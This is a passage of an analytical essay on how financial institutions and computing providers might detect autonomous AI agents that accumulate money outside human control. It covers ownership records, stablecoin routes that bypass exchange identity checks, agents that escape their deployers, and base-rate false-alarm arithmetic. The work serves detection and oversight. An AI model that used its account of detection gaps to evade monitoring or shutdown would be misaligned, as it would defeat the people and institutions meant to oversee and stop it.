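Timing may not help much either. All three experts whom Bollinger and colleagues asked about behavioural signs doubted that timing could reliably distinguish autonomous AI from AI that people direct. One noted that an agent with no deadline might work through a task in steps that looked human without trying to deceive anyone. The experts had more confidence in signs of excess, such as an attacker doing far more than the job requires. A financial equivalent might be an owner who invests every cent of every payment, though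 some savings apps already come close to that.

A lack of ordinary expenses may be a better sign of automated control than fast payments, because speed alone doesn't show whether a person is behind the account. If a business earns 20,000 a month for a year but never pays wages, rent, tax or its owner, the bank has good reason to ask who runs it. There may still be an innocent explanation, since the owner may have another job or pay those costs from an account elsewhere.

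This premise is probably true today for personal and new small-business accounts. It is already false for declared traders, and it will become less true for everyone else as lawful agents spread.

### Who knows who owns the money?

Knowing who owns the account, where the money went and what business the customer claims to be in would, in principle, settle most of the remaining cases. As the table shows, no single institution normally has all three facts.

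| Who | What they can usually see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | The customer's identity, stated business and payments | What the customer holds at a broker |
| Broker | The client's identity and investments there | Who paid the client originally |
| Computing provider | The customer's bills and usage | Where the customer's income came from |
| Crypto exchange | Its customers' deposits and withdrawals, and often their identity | Who controls the outside addresses |
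| Anyone reading a public blockchain | Transfers between addresses | The names behind the addresses |

In the worked example, the bank can see that 16,000 went to a broker. If the brokerage account is in the customer's name, the customer still has the money, which is good evidence against a mule. This fact separates an accumulating AI from a mule more clearly than any other, but it doesn't show whether a person made the decision. It is also the fact most likely to end the investigation, because an analyst looking for money laundering could reasonably close the case at this point.

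Ownership records have a similar limitation. Mao and colleagues point out that current identity rules assume a human account holder, so it is unclear who the customer is when an agent controls the account. The bank will still have a name on file, but that person might direct the software, might have lent their name and ignored the account since, or, if the documents are false, might not exist. The records and transactions could look the same in all three cases.

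There may also be a person who launched the system but no longer controls it. Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for systems that nobody can shut down. They note that someone could deploy one deliberately, or that an agent built to serve users could escape. Finding the person who deployed the system would help establish responsibility but wouldn't necessarily stop it.

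Qu and colleagues describe three ways the copies of an agent might share money with their developer. Each copy could keep its own wallet, all copies could use one wallet with the developer, or each could keep some money and pass on part of any surplus above a set amount. If a copy earns 20,000, spends 4,000 on computing and sends half of the remaining 16,000 to the developer, it retains 40% of its income. If the investigator treats the copy and the developer as one owner, the retained share is 80%.

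Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers have a reason to build them. This strengthens the case for checking ownership, since regular payments from many agents to one wallet would lead investigators towards a person who benefits and may still be able to shut the agents down. If a copy kept all its earnings, investigators would have no such payments to follow.

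On blockchains, whether an accumulating AI stands out depends largely on where it changes cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Marino and Juels explain that identity checks mostly take place at exchanges and similar services. Some stablecoin issuers can also freeze funds. But an AI that can earn stablecoins and spend them directly on computing may rarely need an exchange.

The computing provider may be better placed than the bank to notice an accumulating AI. Bollinger and colleagues report that a small number of companies run most frontier models, so any system that depends on one has to send its requests to them. One of their interviewees considered monitoring that traffic the most reliable method available, and they suggest unusual bills as additional evidence. A successful start-up would also have a fast-growing bill, so the provider would still need to know who the customer was.

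Combining these sources would require institutions to share data they now keep separate. Bollinger and colleagues found no institution that brings financial records, network traffic and other evidence together to look for AI systems outside human control. One interviewee thought voluntary sharing of AI safety data "deeply unlikely", and saw regulation as the only realistic way to get it.

An accumulating AI would plausibly stand out where its money stays with banks and brokers that know their customers, because the facts needed to identify it would often exist. This is much less plausible when the money moves into cryptocurrency. Even a complete record of assets would not show whether the named owner controlled them.

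### One account in a million

Suppose one account in a million belongs to an accumulating AI. This figure is invented, since nobody knows the real one. Suppose also that the measures find 90% of these accounts and wrongly flag 0.5% of innocent ones, about the same rates as the graph model in the Indian mule study. For every million accounts, the expected results are:

AI accounts flagged = 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

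innocent accounts flagged = 999,999 × 0.005 = 5,000

About 1 alert in 5,600 would be right. At OCBC's pace of about 100 cases a week, analysts would need 50 weeks to check the alerts from a million accounts and would probably find one AI. If accumulating AIs were ten times as common, about 1 alert in 560 would be right.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one innocent account in 1.1 million for half the alerts to be right. None of the tests on mules came close to showing a rate that low, and the Indian test set, with about 14,000 accounts, was far too small to measure it.

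The 90% is also a generous estimate. The Indian model was trained on confirmed mules, and there are no confirmed accumulating AIs to train on. Simulated ones would have the same weakness as synthetic data on mules. The false-alarm rate might also be higher. *CyberAId (2026)* describes false alarms as a structural problem for the rules electronic-money companies use to detect ordinary laundering.

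Additional checks could make the number of false alarms more manageable. Suppose software first removes accounts that pay wages, rent or ordinary personal expenses, leaving 2% of the false alarms. Analysts then ask the remaining customers about their business, and 5% of the innocent ones can't give a satisfactory answer. Each check also misses 10% of the AI accounts that reach it. These rates are also invented.

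| After this check | Innocent accounts per million | AI accounts per million | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and pass-through | 5,000 | 0.90 | 1 in 5,600 |
| No wages, rent or personal spending | 100 | 0.81 | 1 in 120 |
| No satisfactory explanation from the customer | 5 | 0.73 | 1 in 8 |

Analysts would have to contact about 100 customers per million accounts, which would take the OCBC team a week. Most of the improvement comes from checking what the account pays for and whether anyone can explain it, so speed mainly shortens the list. The result would be worse if lawful customers with agents also tended to invest everything and pay their living costs from another bank.

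Turnover, dwell time and pass-through alone would produce too many alerts to check when the accounts being sought are this rare. Further checks could reduce the alerts to a manageable number, but nobody has tested them on real accounts.

### A flag that starts with a question

One reply to this calculation is that an alert can be useful without identifying an AI. A software engineer interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues thought looking for technical differences between agents and people was futile, and recommended monitoring both the same way. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that such traces are valuable because they help find activity that deserves investigation, whether a person or an agent is behind it.

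Banks already do much of this work. If one account in 1,000 belongs to a mule, the same rates would produce about 900 correct mule alerts per million accounts alongside the 5,000 false ones. The one or so alerts caused by an accumulating AI would add almost nothing to the workload. The analyst would just have to keep the case open after finding that the money went to the customer's own investments.

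The bank therefore has to ask who decides what the account does. A customer who uses an agent lawfully should be able to name the service, explain where the income comes from and turn the agent off. Someone who lent their name to the account may not know who its customers are. If nobody can be reached, or the identity documents are false, the bank has grounds to act under its existing rules without proving that software controlled the account. The same questions would expose some human fraudsters who use borrowed identities.

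The reply works less well when a real person answers convincingly for a system they no longer direct. The bank could ask for evidence of control, such as a temporary change to the agent's spending limit. A successful change would show that the person can control that setting, but not that they could stop the whole system.

The response also has to allow for false positives. Even after software has narrowed the list to about 100 customers per million, more than 99 in 100 of those listed would be innocent. A request for information would take most of them a few minutes to answer, while an automatic freeze could stop an honest business from paying its suppliers.
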